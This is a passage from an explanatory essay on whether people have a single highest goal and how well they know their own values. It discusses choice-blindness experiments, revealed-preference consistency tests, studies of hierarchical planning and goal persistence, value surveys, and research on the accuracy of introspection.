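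Richard Moran, who explains Evans's remark by saying that people are responsible for their attitudes, distinguishes two questions that can be asked in almost the same words. Suppose a woman's brother apologises for something he did years ago, and she says she doesn't know what she feels. She may mean she can't identify her feeling. Her question is then theoretical, and a perceptive friend might answer it for her. Or she may mean she doesn't know what *to* feel, because she hasn't decided whether the apology makes up for what he did. That question is deliberative, and she answers it by thinking about her brother and the apology.

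Moran calls it avowal when someone states an attitude on the strength of their reasons for it, and attribution when they state it on the strength of evidence about themselves. A therapist might convince a patient, from his missed birthdays and sarcastic remarks, that he resents his brother. The patient may be right to accept this. But when he thinks about his brother, he finds nothing to resent, so he can attribute the resentment to himself but can't avow it. Moran argues that better evidence would not change this. Even a man who could infer his own attitudes perfectly from such evidence would lack the ordinary authority to speak for what he thinks.

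Moran argues that a person can undo a decision by treating it as evidence. His example is someone who settles a question by tossing a coin and then tosses it again "to make sure", which misunderstands what the first toss was for. He also discusses Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to give up gambling. Back at the tables, the gambler sees that yesterday's resolution is now only a fact about his past, and that it won't keep him away unless he renews it. If he consults his record to predict whether he will play, he has stopped deciding. Yet he would be foolish to ignore his record, and Moran accepts that people can't avoid either point of view, deciding or predicting. The man in Ainslie's example has to take both at once when he goes to bed early because he expects tonight's choice to set the pattern for the next three nights.

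Moran's account differs from Byrne's rule, by which a person looks at what is desirable to detect a desire she already has. In Moran's central cases, she is forming the attitude she then reports. He treats the link between her reasons and her attitude as a demand she makes on herself as a rational agent, and she can fail to meet it. The man who has given up smoking has concluded that cigarettes are bad for him, but he craves them as much as before. So a woman can learn by this method that she now puts friendship above her career only if her verdict governs what she then wants. She can't confirm this by deliberating further.

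### Adopting a goal

Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, applies a similar idea to whole lives. He defines a life goal as a final goal towards which a person has successfully adopted an "optimizing mindset". Such a person guards the goal against change, looks for better ways to pursue it, and pursues it beyond the limits of a particular role. A doctor who works hard to save her patients but never considers other ways of saving lives has a "life plan" rather than a life goal. Gloor includes the word "successfully" because people can deceive themselves. Someone might work mainly to keep believing that he cares about a cause, while pursuing more basic needs.

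Nobody has to have a life goal, and a person can have several. Gloor thinks people adopt life goals much as they plan a weekend. In his example, he has to choose between going skiing and staying at home. He pictures each weekend and notices that he wants both comfort and an active life. He already knows which option would be warmer, but he has to decide how much warmth should count. He does this partly by redescribing the options until one seems right. If he chooses skiing, he comes to see staying at home as "lazy and boring" rather than "warm and cosy". Similarly, someone may come to see a demanding cause as difficult but meaningful, or may reject it and come to value the freedom she keeps.

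Gloor concedes that people can use this kind of redescription to rationalise. Redescription also makes their later reports hard to interpret, because a skier who now sincerely finds staying at home boring may believe that he always did. Adopting a life goal doesn't always feel like a choice either, since a person may feel unable even to contemplate living differently. Gloor mentions someone with agoraphobia whose life goal is to spend happy moments near her house. We might suspect that she adopted this goal to cope with her fear, but Gloor finds it hard to say exactly how such a goal differs from one that is merely unusual.

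A cautious person could adopt the goal of doing whatever she would decide on after long reflection in ideal conditions. This may not give her an answer to discover. Gloor points out that even then no option may stand out, and that small differences in where she starts could change where she ends up. Two people who follow the same procedure might also reach different conclusions, because each would have to make her own judgements along the way.

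In Minds Almost Meeting's *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard defines aspiration as the extended process of working to acquire a new value. A man who tries to enjoy exercise because he already cares about his health isn't aspiring, because he is only serving an old value better. Someone who pursues a great career because she already wants one is ambitious rather than aspiring. But a student who suspects that there is something in classical music that she can't yet hear has to listen attentively, try to like it and learn what to notice. Her existing goals only partly explain why she does this, and the rest of her reason is a value she can't yet fully appreciate or explain.

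Robin Hanson objects that she may just be finding out what she likes. A man who thinks he dislikes mushrooms enjoys them in a lasagne, then in a sauce, and finally on their own, and realizes that he likes them. He would have liked them twelve years earlier if he had tried them. Decision theorists can describe this without saying that his values changed. He likes mushrooms in some possible worlds and not in others, and he has learned which kind of world he is in.

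Callard answers that it is trivially true that people had the potential to become whatever they became. We could say that a student who learns some geometry always had the potential to learn it, but she still had to do the learning. Callard allows for a range of cases. Mushrooms are at one end, because tasting them is nearly enough. She also warns that people can try too hard, as when someone determined to fall in love with a suitable partner fails to do so.

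Neither of them can easily settle the matter. Hanson can always describe a new value as an old disposition, whatever the person did to acquire it. His description is most informative when the disposition was specific and almost any exposure would have revealed it. If a different teacher would have led the student to love jazz instead, we learn very little about what she wanted before the lessons by saying "she always liked this."

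### Answers made up on the spot

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, goes much further in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*. He argues that people have no store of beliefs and motives to consult. When someone asks them what they want, their brains improvise an answer, guided by memories of earlier answers, which keeps them fairly consistent. Chater compares real people to Anna Karenina. Readers can argue about why she threw herself under the train, but no hidden fact would settle the argument, because Tolstoy's text is all there is. Chater thinks that if Anna had been a real person and had survived, her own explanation would have been one more interpretation.

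Evidence for this view comes from experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

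Participants noticed the switch at the time on 13 per cent of these trials. They noticed no more than 27 per cent of switches even when they could look for as long as they liked and the two faces were not very similar. Overall, they detected about a quarter of the switches, including those they reported only later. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. This is confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own conduct. The researchers found these explanations about as confident and detailed as the ones people gave for their real choices.

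The team and others have since found the effect with different materials. Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a stall in a supermarket in 2010 and switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. In 2012 the same researchers reversed statements on a survey of moral opinions, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

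A false report can also change what people prefer later. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Chater and colleagues let participants choose again between the same faces. After an unnoticed switch, participants became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported similar results for political attitudes in 2018. They altered some of the participants' answers, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When the researchers asked again later in the session, attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had asked to give arguments for the altered answers. The researchers then obtained the same results with a second group.

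One objection is that little was at stake. People have no reason to remember which of two strangers they found prettier, and a polite shopper may not want to quarrel about jam. But shoppers who expected to take home a jar of the variety they had chosen were no better at noticing the switch. The objection is stronger against conclusions about deeply held values. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues ran a political version of the experiment in Argentina, published in 2017, and found that answers people gave with strong agreement and high confidence were very hard to reverse. Unlike an earlier Swedish study, theirs found no change in how people intended to vote. The woman with the soup would probably notice if someone handed her a questionnaire on which she had apparently denied caring about her friends.

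The Argentine researchers also found that people were less confident in the altered answers even when they didn't detect the change. This is awkward for Chater because it suggests that some of the original attitude remained and was affecting them. He could say that it was only a memory of the earlier answer. But once he allows memories that steer later answers and resist correction, his "precedents" begin to do much of what other people expect stored values to do. The experiments show that people can fail to check their explanations against their choices, but not that there was no preference behind the choices.

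### Learning about one's values from reward

In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed nearly the reverse of Chater's view. They start from people who say they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they got it, or who are embarrassed by what they considered the highest aim of human life as teenagers. These people seem to have had beliefs about their values and corrected them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain uses reward, meaning its own signals of pleasure, disgust and so on, as evidence about what the person values, and updates its estimate as it would for any other fact.

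Their example is a man who tastes escamoles and enjoys them, so he raises his estimate of how much he values them. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, and his disgust lowers it. On reflection, he realises that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth. His disgust is therefore weaker evidence about his values than he thought, and he partly restores his earlier estimate. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Wet pavement makes rain likely, but less so once you learn that the sprinklers were on.

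We can put numbers to it. Suppose that before feeling any disgust he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he is really against eating larvae, which we can call $V$, and independently a 0.5 chance that he has an automatic aversion to insects, $H$. Suppose too that either would be certain to produce disgust, and that nothing else would. When he feels disgust, the probability of $V$ rises to

$$P(V \mid \text{disgust}) = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46$$

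When he then learns that he does have the automatic aversion, it falls back to 0.3, because $H$ already accounts for the disgust.

Their account doesn't require any real values for the man to learn about. In a section added after readers commented, Wentworth and Lorell say that people *reason as though* there were such values, and leave open whether there are. In the discussion that followed, they compared reward to a television screen and values to an apple shown on it. A program generated the picture, and there is no real apple. A viewer can still learn about the apple, and can predict that a mark on its skin will be there a minute later. If half the screen turns blue, she will conclude that the television is faulty, not that half the apple has changed colour.

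They also compared values to Harry Potter, about whom readers can discover new things although he doesn't exist. Chater uses Anna Karenina to make the opposite point. The two comparisons are compatible, because a text can settle some questions about a character and leave others open. A woman's history of rewards might show that she values friendship without showing whether she values it more than music.

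Several readers thought that the word "learning" implied too much. One pointed out that to say you are learning about something implies that your beliefs are converging on a fact, and he doubted that people's desires converge on anything. Another described falling ill and finding no meaning in singing, which he normally loved. He could say either that the illness was interfering with the signal or that he values singing only when he is well. With no real object to check the signal against, he saw no principled way to decide whether the signal was wrong or his values had changed.

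The reply was that ordinary scientific models contain quantities of this kind. If we estimate the temperature of a gas from the speeds of its particles, a little uncertainty remains even when we know every speed. Two people with the same rewards could therefore reach different conclusions about their values because they began with different assumptions. But the uncertainty about the gas is tiny, whereas people disagree completely about whether they would enter a machine that gave them perfect experiences in place of real life. If only their starting assumptions divide them, the rewards leave a very large question unanswered.

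Other readers objected that Wentworth and Lorell mistake change for discovery, since the teenager's values may have changed as he grew up. One of them wrote that wine maturing in a barrel is not becoming what it always was. People also say that something used to be the centre of their lives and no longer is, which doesn't imply that they were ever wrong about it. Everyday speech therefore supports both descriptions, but Wentworth and Lorell rely only on the expressions that suggest discovery.

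### Telling discovery, change and decision apart

Suppose a woman spends a month thinking about her life and concludes that friendship matters more to her than her career. If she has discovered this, there should be signs of it from before that month. She might have turned down a promotion that would have taken her away from her friends, or felt relieved when a work trip fell through. Someone who had read her diaries might have predicted her conclusion. She needs records made at the time because her memory is poor evidence. Participants in the choice-blindness studies sincerely explained choices they had never made, and Gloor's skier may come to believe that he always found staying at home boring.

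If her values changed, the old records should fit her old values and show that she accepted the promotion gladly and felt no conflict. We would then look for something that could have changed her values in the meantime, such as a bereavement or a new friend, and would expect her feelings to have begun shifting before she could report a verdict.

If a woman reflects and decides that friendship matters more to her than work, her decision should depend on the reasons she considered. Had she thought seriously about what her work does for other people, she might have concluded the opposite. Her decision should also affect how she treats her lapses. If she cancels on a friend to finish a report, she would think she had let her friend down and try to do better. If she had only predicted her own behaviour, she would instead lower her estimate of how much friendship matters to her.

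An experimenter could separate these possibilities more clearly by recording people's choices for some weeks, then asking a random half of them to reflect on the arguments, with the order varied from person to person. If reflection reveals a value that was already there, the earlier choices should predict the outcome and the order should make little difference. If the order decides the outcome, reflection is helping to produce the value. Choice-blindness researchers could also tell participants about the trick and measure their preferences again. People who had only inferred their new attitude from a forged answer should abandon it, whereas those persuaded by their own arguments might keep it.

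Real cases will often combine discovery and decision. The woman may have cared about both friendship and work for years, and her records may show this clearly but not which she put first. She could then have discovered that she values both and decided, during that month, how to rank them.

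## Whether human choices and plans show a single ordering

If a woman ranks friendship above work, the ranking should show in how she spends her evenings and her money. The four positions predict different things about her choices. If she has one highest goal, as Aristotle and Aquinas thought, she should settle every trade-off by what best serves that goal, and all her reasons should lead back to it. If her highest goals are hidden, her choices should still be orderly, but they should fit something like status better than the goals she names. If she has several goals with nothing above them, her reasons should lead back to different goals, and her choices may depend on which goal is active at the time. If she settles her values by reflecting, her choices should be least orderly on questions she has never thought about. Orderly choices would therefore fit more than one position.

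### Testing choices for contradictions

Economists look for an ordering by checking whether a person's purchases contradict each other. Suppose a shopper has £10 a week to spend on apples and pears. In the first week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for £8, with £2 left over for more fruit, so her purchase reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. In the second week the prices are swapped. She buys 4 apples and 2 pears for £10, although 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost £8. This reveals the opposite preference, so no utility function on which more fruit is better can represent both choices.

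She has broken the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which also covers longer chains of choices. If someone's choices show that she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she must not choose C when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices obeys this rule exactly when some utility function could have produced them.

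Since a single slip is enough to break the rule, economists also measure how badly someone breaks it. Afriat's efficiency index, a number $e$ between 0 and 1, does this by shrinking the budgets. Let $p_i$ be the prices on one occasion, $x_i$ the basket the person chose, and $x_j$ another basket. The choice now counts as evidence that she prefers $x_i$ to $x_j$ only if

$$e\,(p_i \cdot x_i) \ge p_i \cdot x_j$$

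The score is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In both weeks the shopper spent £10 when the other basket cost £8, so the condition is $10e \ge 8$ and her score is 0.8. Roughly speaking, she may have wasted up to a fifth of her money by being inconsistent.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who is (more) rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at a rate of exchange that varied from round to round. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid a quarter of a euro for each point in that round's winning account.

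The average score was 0.881, which means that removing every contradiction would require shrinking the average person's budgets by about 12 per cent. In an earlier laboratory version with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets, a harder test. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger people, and people on low incomes about 3 points lower than people on high incomes. Choi and colleagues also found that, after allowing for income and education, households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth for each standard deviation higher that the person in charge of their finances scored. They take this as a sign that the test measures skill at making decisions. If they are right, many of the contradictions were mistakes rather than signs of a divided mind.

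### An ordering without a hierarchy

Most people's choices in this experiment came fairly close to a single ordering. But the axiom doesn't limit what the person is trying to achieve. Someone who put every point in the same account in every round would get a perfect score, because she would be maximising the points in that account. She would also give up expected earnings whenever the other account was cheaper, since both were equally likely to pay. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and scored the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

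A person with two separate final goals can also score perfectly. For example, a woman might spend half her money on presents for friends and half on concert tickets, whatever the prices. She has £10 a week. In the first week, presents cost £1 a unit and tickets £2, so she buys 5 units of presents and 2.5 of tickets. The next week the prices swap, and she buys 2.5 units of presents and 5 of tickets. In each week the other week's basket would have cost £12.50, which she couldn't afford, so her choices never contradict each other. A utility function that multiplies the two quantities would produce exactly these purchases, yet she doesn't care about either her friends or music for the sake of anything else.

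The Dutch experiment was also poorly suited to revealing several goals, because both accounts paid in euros. A participant could spend the money on her children, her church or a holiday, and she could decide how much risk to take without weighing these against each other. Participants also had to click somewhere on the line, so they couldn't show that they lacked a preference. Outside the experiment, a person with no preference between two careers can put off choosing, as Wentworth's committee keeps whichever pizza it has.

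Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues list several causes, including slips of the mouse and rules of thumb people use because working out the best choice is tiring. A person's preferences may also depend on something that changes between rounds, such as what she has come to expect. Her choices can then contradict each other, even though they would be consistent if that factor stayed fixed. We'd expect such contradictions from a mind guided by different goals at different times, but a mind with one goal and a shifting sense of what counts as a loss could make the same choices.

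### Plans with subgoals

Experiments on planning come closer to the idea of a hierarchy, because they test whether people treat some goals as steps towards others. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016) had people plan journeys on an imaginary underground railway while a scanner recorded their brain activity. A traveller could plan station by station, or by choosing which lines to take and where to change. A route through twelve stations on three lines takes twelve items to describe the first way, but only three lines and two changes the second way. Participants' behaviour fitted a plan organised by lines. Activity in two areas towards the front of the brain, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the premotor cortex, rose as such a plan became more demanding to represent.

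This experiment tested two levels, lines and stations. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* also places one level of subgoals above individual actions. In its model, people choose subgoals that make the actions easier to work out, and the model predicted people's choice of subgoals well in a large experiment. That supports Yudkowsky's view that planners use instrumental goals to save computation. But in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues found that people divided a task into parts almost optimally, then combined the parts greedily, taking what looked best at each step. A highest goal would have to guide how the parts are combined, which people did less well than the dividing.

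A 2026 study by Grossman and colleagues in *Neuron* shows that people structure their behaviour hierarchically when they pursue goals, according to *When breaking down helps you move forward*, a commentary by Liang and Klein-Flügge (2026) in the same issue. *The representation and valuation of subgoals in the human brain during model-based hierarchical behavior* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, describes a task in which 29 people had to reach a series of subgoals in the right order. From scans of the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the researchers could tell which subgoal a person was pursuing. The signal persisted, as it would have to if people used it to keep their place in the sequence. The manuscript also reports signals in the frontal cortex that matched the values a hierarchical planning model assigned to the options.

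These results are good evidence that the brain represents subgoals, and that researchers aren't merely reading a hierarchy into behaviour, as Alexander's onlookers did with the robot. But they concern subgoals within one task. The experimenters chose the task's purpose, and participants accepted it for an hour or so, presumably for money, out of curiosity or to help with research. The scans don't show whether those motives serve a single highest goal, because a person with five unrelated final goals would also need to divide an underground journey into lines.

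Sneha Aenugu's doctoral thesis, *Building agency* (2027), describes games in which players chose their own goals and could switch between them, while the game sometimes made a goal less valuable. Players tended to stay with a goal for too long. Aenugu explains this by "momentum", which combines how much progress a player has made toward a goal with how fast she is making it. The simplest version multiplies the two. Suppose two goals each take ten steps. A player has completed 6 steps of the first, at half a step per turn, and 2 steps of the second, at 1.2 steps per turn. The first has a momentum of 3 and the second has 2.4, so she would stay with the first, even though it needs 8 more turns and the second needs only about 7.

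In a later game each goal had subgoals, and momentum helped to explain why players persisted at both levels. Brain scans of 29 players suggest that partly separate systems track goals and subgoals (Aenugu 2026). There are again two levels, but here players could choose the upper one. Aenugu doesn't think a single goal governs a whole life. Someone training to be a surgeon still needs food and company, so a mind has to be able to interrupt one goal for another and return to it later. Aquinas could reply that the surgeon wants food and company as parts of her complete good, and the games don't disprove this.

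People can also pursue two goals in a single movement. In *Neural basis of compositional control*, Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026) studied people who used a joystick to chase targets that differed in speed and reward. According to From the Labs, a research blog at Baylor College of Medicine, the researchers think that the brain blends simpler strategies, such as heading for one target or the other, while a "meta-controller" keeps adjusting how much each goal counts. The meta-controller adjusts the weights of the goals but is not itself a highest goal, because players steer towards a target to win the reward.

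### Why people hold on to a chosen goal

Aenugu's players are typical in staying with a goal for too long. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2026), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review evidence that people become attached to a goal simply by choosing it. In one study they discuss, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterwards tended to stick with their choice. They had not yet invested anything in it, so the usual explanation, that people hate to waste what they have already invested, does not fit this result.

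People choose differently between the same two options depending on whether they have already adopted one as a goal, which makes it hard to infer a fixed ordering from their behaviour. A utility function could still represent their choices if it treated "reaching the goal I chose" and "reaching the goal I rejected" as different outcomes. But then much of the ordering would come from the person's recent history, as it did for Wentworth's traveller between New York and Boston.

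Holton and colleagues give three reasons why this stubbornness may be useful. First, it saves effort, because someone who decided in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes while shopping. Second, it protects her from temptation in the evening, when she walks past a takeaway and her preferences briefly reverse in the way Ainslie describes. Third, a concrete goal can motivate her when the value behind it is too abstract to guide each action. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people take up a sport for exercise or company, but once the game begins they want to win.

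Sidgwick's example shows how an instrumental goal can come to look final. A footballer absorbed in a match would probably say that she wants to score because she wants to win, and she might give no further reason. She may even keep playing after the game has stopped being healthy or sociable. Her answer would be true during the match, but we would learn little from it about why she plays football.

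Attention seems to be part of the explanation. In one experiment, people worked towards a chosen goal while being told how valuable it and the alternatives were. They paid less and less attention to the alternatives, but still reacted when their own goal lost value. Holton (2024) found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were less committed to their goals, and did better than others in settings where most people persist for too long. So a person who says that nothing matters to her as much as her present project may be accurately reporting what she notices, because she has stopped paying attention to the alternatives.

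People can be stubborn about a goal while remaining flexible about the means. Someone who wants to make lasagne but finds the shop has no lasagne sheets may drive to another shop before considering a curry, as we'd expect if the shopping served the lasagne. But Holton and colleagues list as an open question how goals at different levels affect one another, including whether commitment to a higher goal carries over to the goals beneath it. Until researchers can answer that for goals as small as making dinner, we can't use experiments on persistence to determine whether a whole life has one highest goal.

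### Climbing from products to values

Market researchers have tried to find people's highest goals by asking them. In *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (1988), Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman describe an interview in which the interviewer starts with a feature of a product and repeatedly asks why it matters. One snack buyer preferred flavoured crisps because their strong taste made her eat fewer. Eating fewer kept her from getting fat and gave her a better figure, which was good for her self-esteem. If someone gets stuck, the interviewer may ask what they would do if the product weren't available. This resembles Yudkowsky's test of imagining that the chocolate has gone.

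The researchers then sort the answers into features, consequences and values, count how often people link one to another, and draw a map of the more common links. Reynolds and Gutman's illustrative map for wine coolers has four values at the top: accomplishment, family life, belonging and self-esteem. This would support the several-goals view if one person held all four, but the map combines many people's answers, so each person might have only one. The map can also contain a chain that nobody gave, if some people supplied the lower links and others the upper ones.

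Laddering also has the same weaknesses as asking "why?" elsewhere. The interviewer expects to arrive at a value and keeps asking until she does, and a polite respondent may supply one to oblige her. Given the choice-blindness results, a fluent ladder doesn't prove that its steps guided the purchase. An interview about crisps also starts from only one kind of choice. To find out whether a person has one highest goal, researchers would also need ladders that start from her work, friendships and hobbies, and would have to check whether they all led to the same value.

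### The circle of values

In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz reports surveys that asked people in twenty countries directly about their values. They rated dozens of values, such as "true friendship" and "social power", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance. Schwartz then used a statistical method that places two values close together on a map if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly.

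The values formed a rough circle, which Schwartz divided into ten kinds of value. Benevolence (care for the people close to you) is next to universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Power and achievement are on the opposite side. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz's explanation is that the same action can often serve neighbouring values, while opposite values tend to conflict. For example, someone who takes a promotion to gain power may have less time to help her friends.

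Part of this opposition is arithmetic. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from her scores. Her ten adjusted scores then add up to about zero, and if one goes up, others must come down. If the ten scores vary equally across people, their average correlation has to be

$$\bar{\rho} = -\frac{1}{10-1} \approx -0.11$$

even if no two values conflict. But this can't explain why power ends up opposite universalism and not beside it, or why similar patterns appear in so many countries.

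McCulloch's circular preferences leave no room for a highest value, but Schwartz's circle is more like a colour wheel. Red lies next to orange and opposite green, and a person can still like red best. We can describe her ratings in the simplest case by

$$r(\theta) = m + a\cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta$ is a value's position on the circle, $\theta_0$ the position of her favourite, $m$ her average rating and $a$ the strength of her preferences. If $m$ is 4, $a$ is 2 and the ten values are evenly spaced, she rates her favourite 6, its neighbours about 5.6 and the value opposite it 2. Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz reported in 2017 that the circle also appears in the ratings of individuals, and not only when researchers compare people. So the circle is compatible with having one most important value.

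A person's most important value isn't necessarily at the top of a strict hierarchy. A woman who gives benevolence a 6 and self-direction a 5 may not want independence as a means of helping her friends. The survey measures how much each value matters to her, not whether one serves another. "Happiness" isn't among the items either, so the goal that Aristotle thought everything else served could not come first. Conflict between values also doesn't show that they lack a common purpose. Revision and sleep compete for a student's evening, although both may help her pass the exam.

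### Results that would count against each position

Yudkowsky's earthquake test could separate the one-goal and several-goals views if researchers applied it across a person's life. Suppose a woman says her highest goal is happiness, and her reasons for valuing work, music and friendship all seem to lead back to it. Researchers then give her good evidence that seeing one demanding friend does nothing for her happiness. If the friendship was only a means, her interest in it should fade, though the stubbornness that Holton and colleagues describe may delay this. If she accepts the evidence but keeps seeing the friend, and responds the same way to similar evidence about her work and music, that would count against her having one highest goal. The several-goals view would lose support if she instead gave up each of them after accepting the evidence.

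The first result may be compatible with Ackrill's reading of Aristotle, which treats friendship as a part of happiness rather than a means to it. To make that reading testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what a happy life contains and how its parts trade off against each other.

Testing the hidden-goals view also requires naming the goal beforehand. If the goal were status, for example, researchers could look for decisions where pursuing status would lead to one choice and the person's stated goals to another. Since Hanson thinks conscious goals explain large choices poorly, choices of career, home and partner would be a good test. If stated goals predicted these choices at least as well as status did, the case for status as a hidden highest goal would be much weaker.

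If people's earlier choices reliably predicted what they endorsed after reflecting, that would count against the view that reflection settles values. Revealed-preference tests could supply those earlier choices, ideally between things people have rarely compared, such as hours of help for two unfamiliar charities. A high consistency score alone wouldn't count against the view because, as Choi and colleagues point out, people sometimes choose consistently by adopting a simple rule that doesn't express their real preferences.

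## How accurately people report what moves them

Laddering interviews and value surveys are only useful if people can say what moves them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't. They thought people usually explain their own choices by working out a plausible cause, much as a stranger would, and mistake this for looking inward.

### Stockings and detergent

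In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, and many seemed worried by the question.

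In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

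Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their responses with theories they share with others in their culture. Suppose someone asks a man why he enjoyed a party, and he says he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked had come. His answer could still be right, because the shared theory may fit his case, but a stranger who knew the theory could have given the same answer.

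Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read a file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments.

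The readers' reports closely matched the guesses, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were almost exactly right about the rating of intelligence, where most people know what ought to count. On the other three ratings, the correlation between the readers' reports and the actual effects ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the guesses were about as inaccurate. If the readers had been observing their own thinking, they should have done better than people who were only guessing.

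Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who explained her answer by saying that her mother used Tide may have been right, because if the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent, about half the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway.

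The job-application study has a similar problem. The researchers measured the effect of the spilled coffee by comparing the average ratings of people who had read different files. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so she could not compare her own reactions to both. An average can also hide opposite effects. If the coffee made half the readers like the woman one point more and the other half one point less, the average effect would be zero, and a reader who correctly reported an effect would seem to be wrong. Critics also objected to the statistical tests and found signs of self-knowledge when they reanalysed the data.

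*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and chose the last because it felt smoothest, without knowing why it felt smoothest. Position influenced people's choices without being one of their goals, since presumably nobody wanted stockings *because* they were on the right. So someone can miss an influence of this kind and still know what she was trying to get.

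Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's original article was among the most cited in the study of consciousness, yet no experimental research programme was continuing its work. They offered their choice-blindness experiments as a way to continue it.

### Homes and films

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured each person's choices separately, so they didn't have to rely on differences between groups. Their five studies had 723 choosers and 421 observers. Each chooser made 100 choices, either between two imaginary rental homes or between two real films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told the choosers to pay attention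 to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, the choosers rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

The researchers then estimated attribute weights from the choices. An attribute weight is how much one feature of an option counts in a choice. In the standard model, the value of an option is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0. A home that scores 1 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.77 to her, and one that scores 0.5 and 1 is worth 0.575, so she picks the larger home. With 100 choices of this kind, the researchers could estimate her weights fairly precisely.

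Many people take shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they consider. When Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts, the standard model was the best fit for only 40 per cent of people. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the standard model, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own weights.

For each chooser, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

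People who used only one attribute inflate these averages, but only slightly. They made up about half of the choosers in the home studies and 15 per cent in the film study. Such a person has a weight of 1 on one attribute and 0 on the other eight, so her correlation is 1 if she names the right attribute and says she ignored the rest, and −1/8 if she names the wrong one. Her score therefore depends on a single fact that is easy to remember. Without these people, the averages fell to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When the researchers looked only at each person's three most important attributes, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

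Choosers found it harder to say how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

These results alone don't show that the choosers looked inward. A renter might notice that she kept picking the larger home and infer that size mattered to her, or she might report what she thinks most renters want. To test both explanations, the researchers showed each observer all of one chooser's choices and asked the observer to estimate that person's weights, paying more for greater accuracy. If choosers relied only on their visible choices and on common knowledge, the observers should have been as accurate as the choosers.

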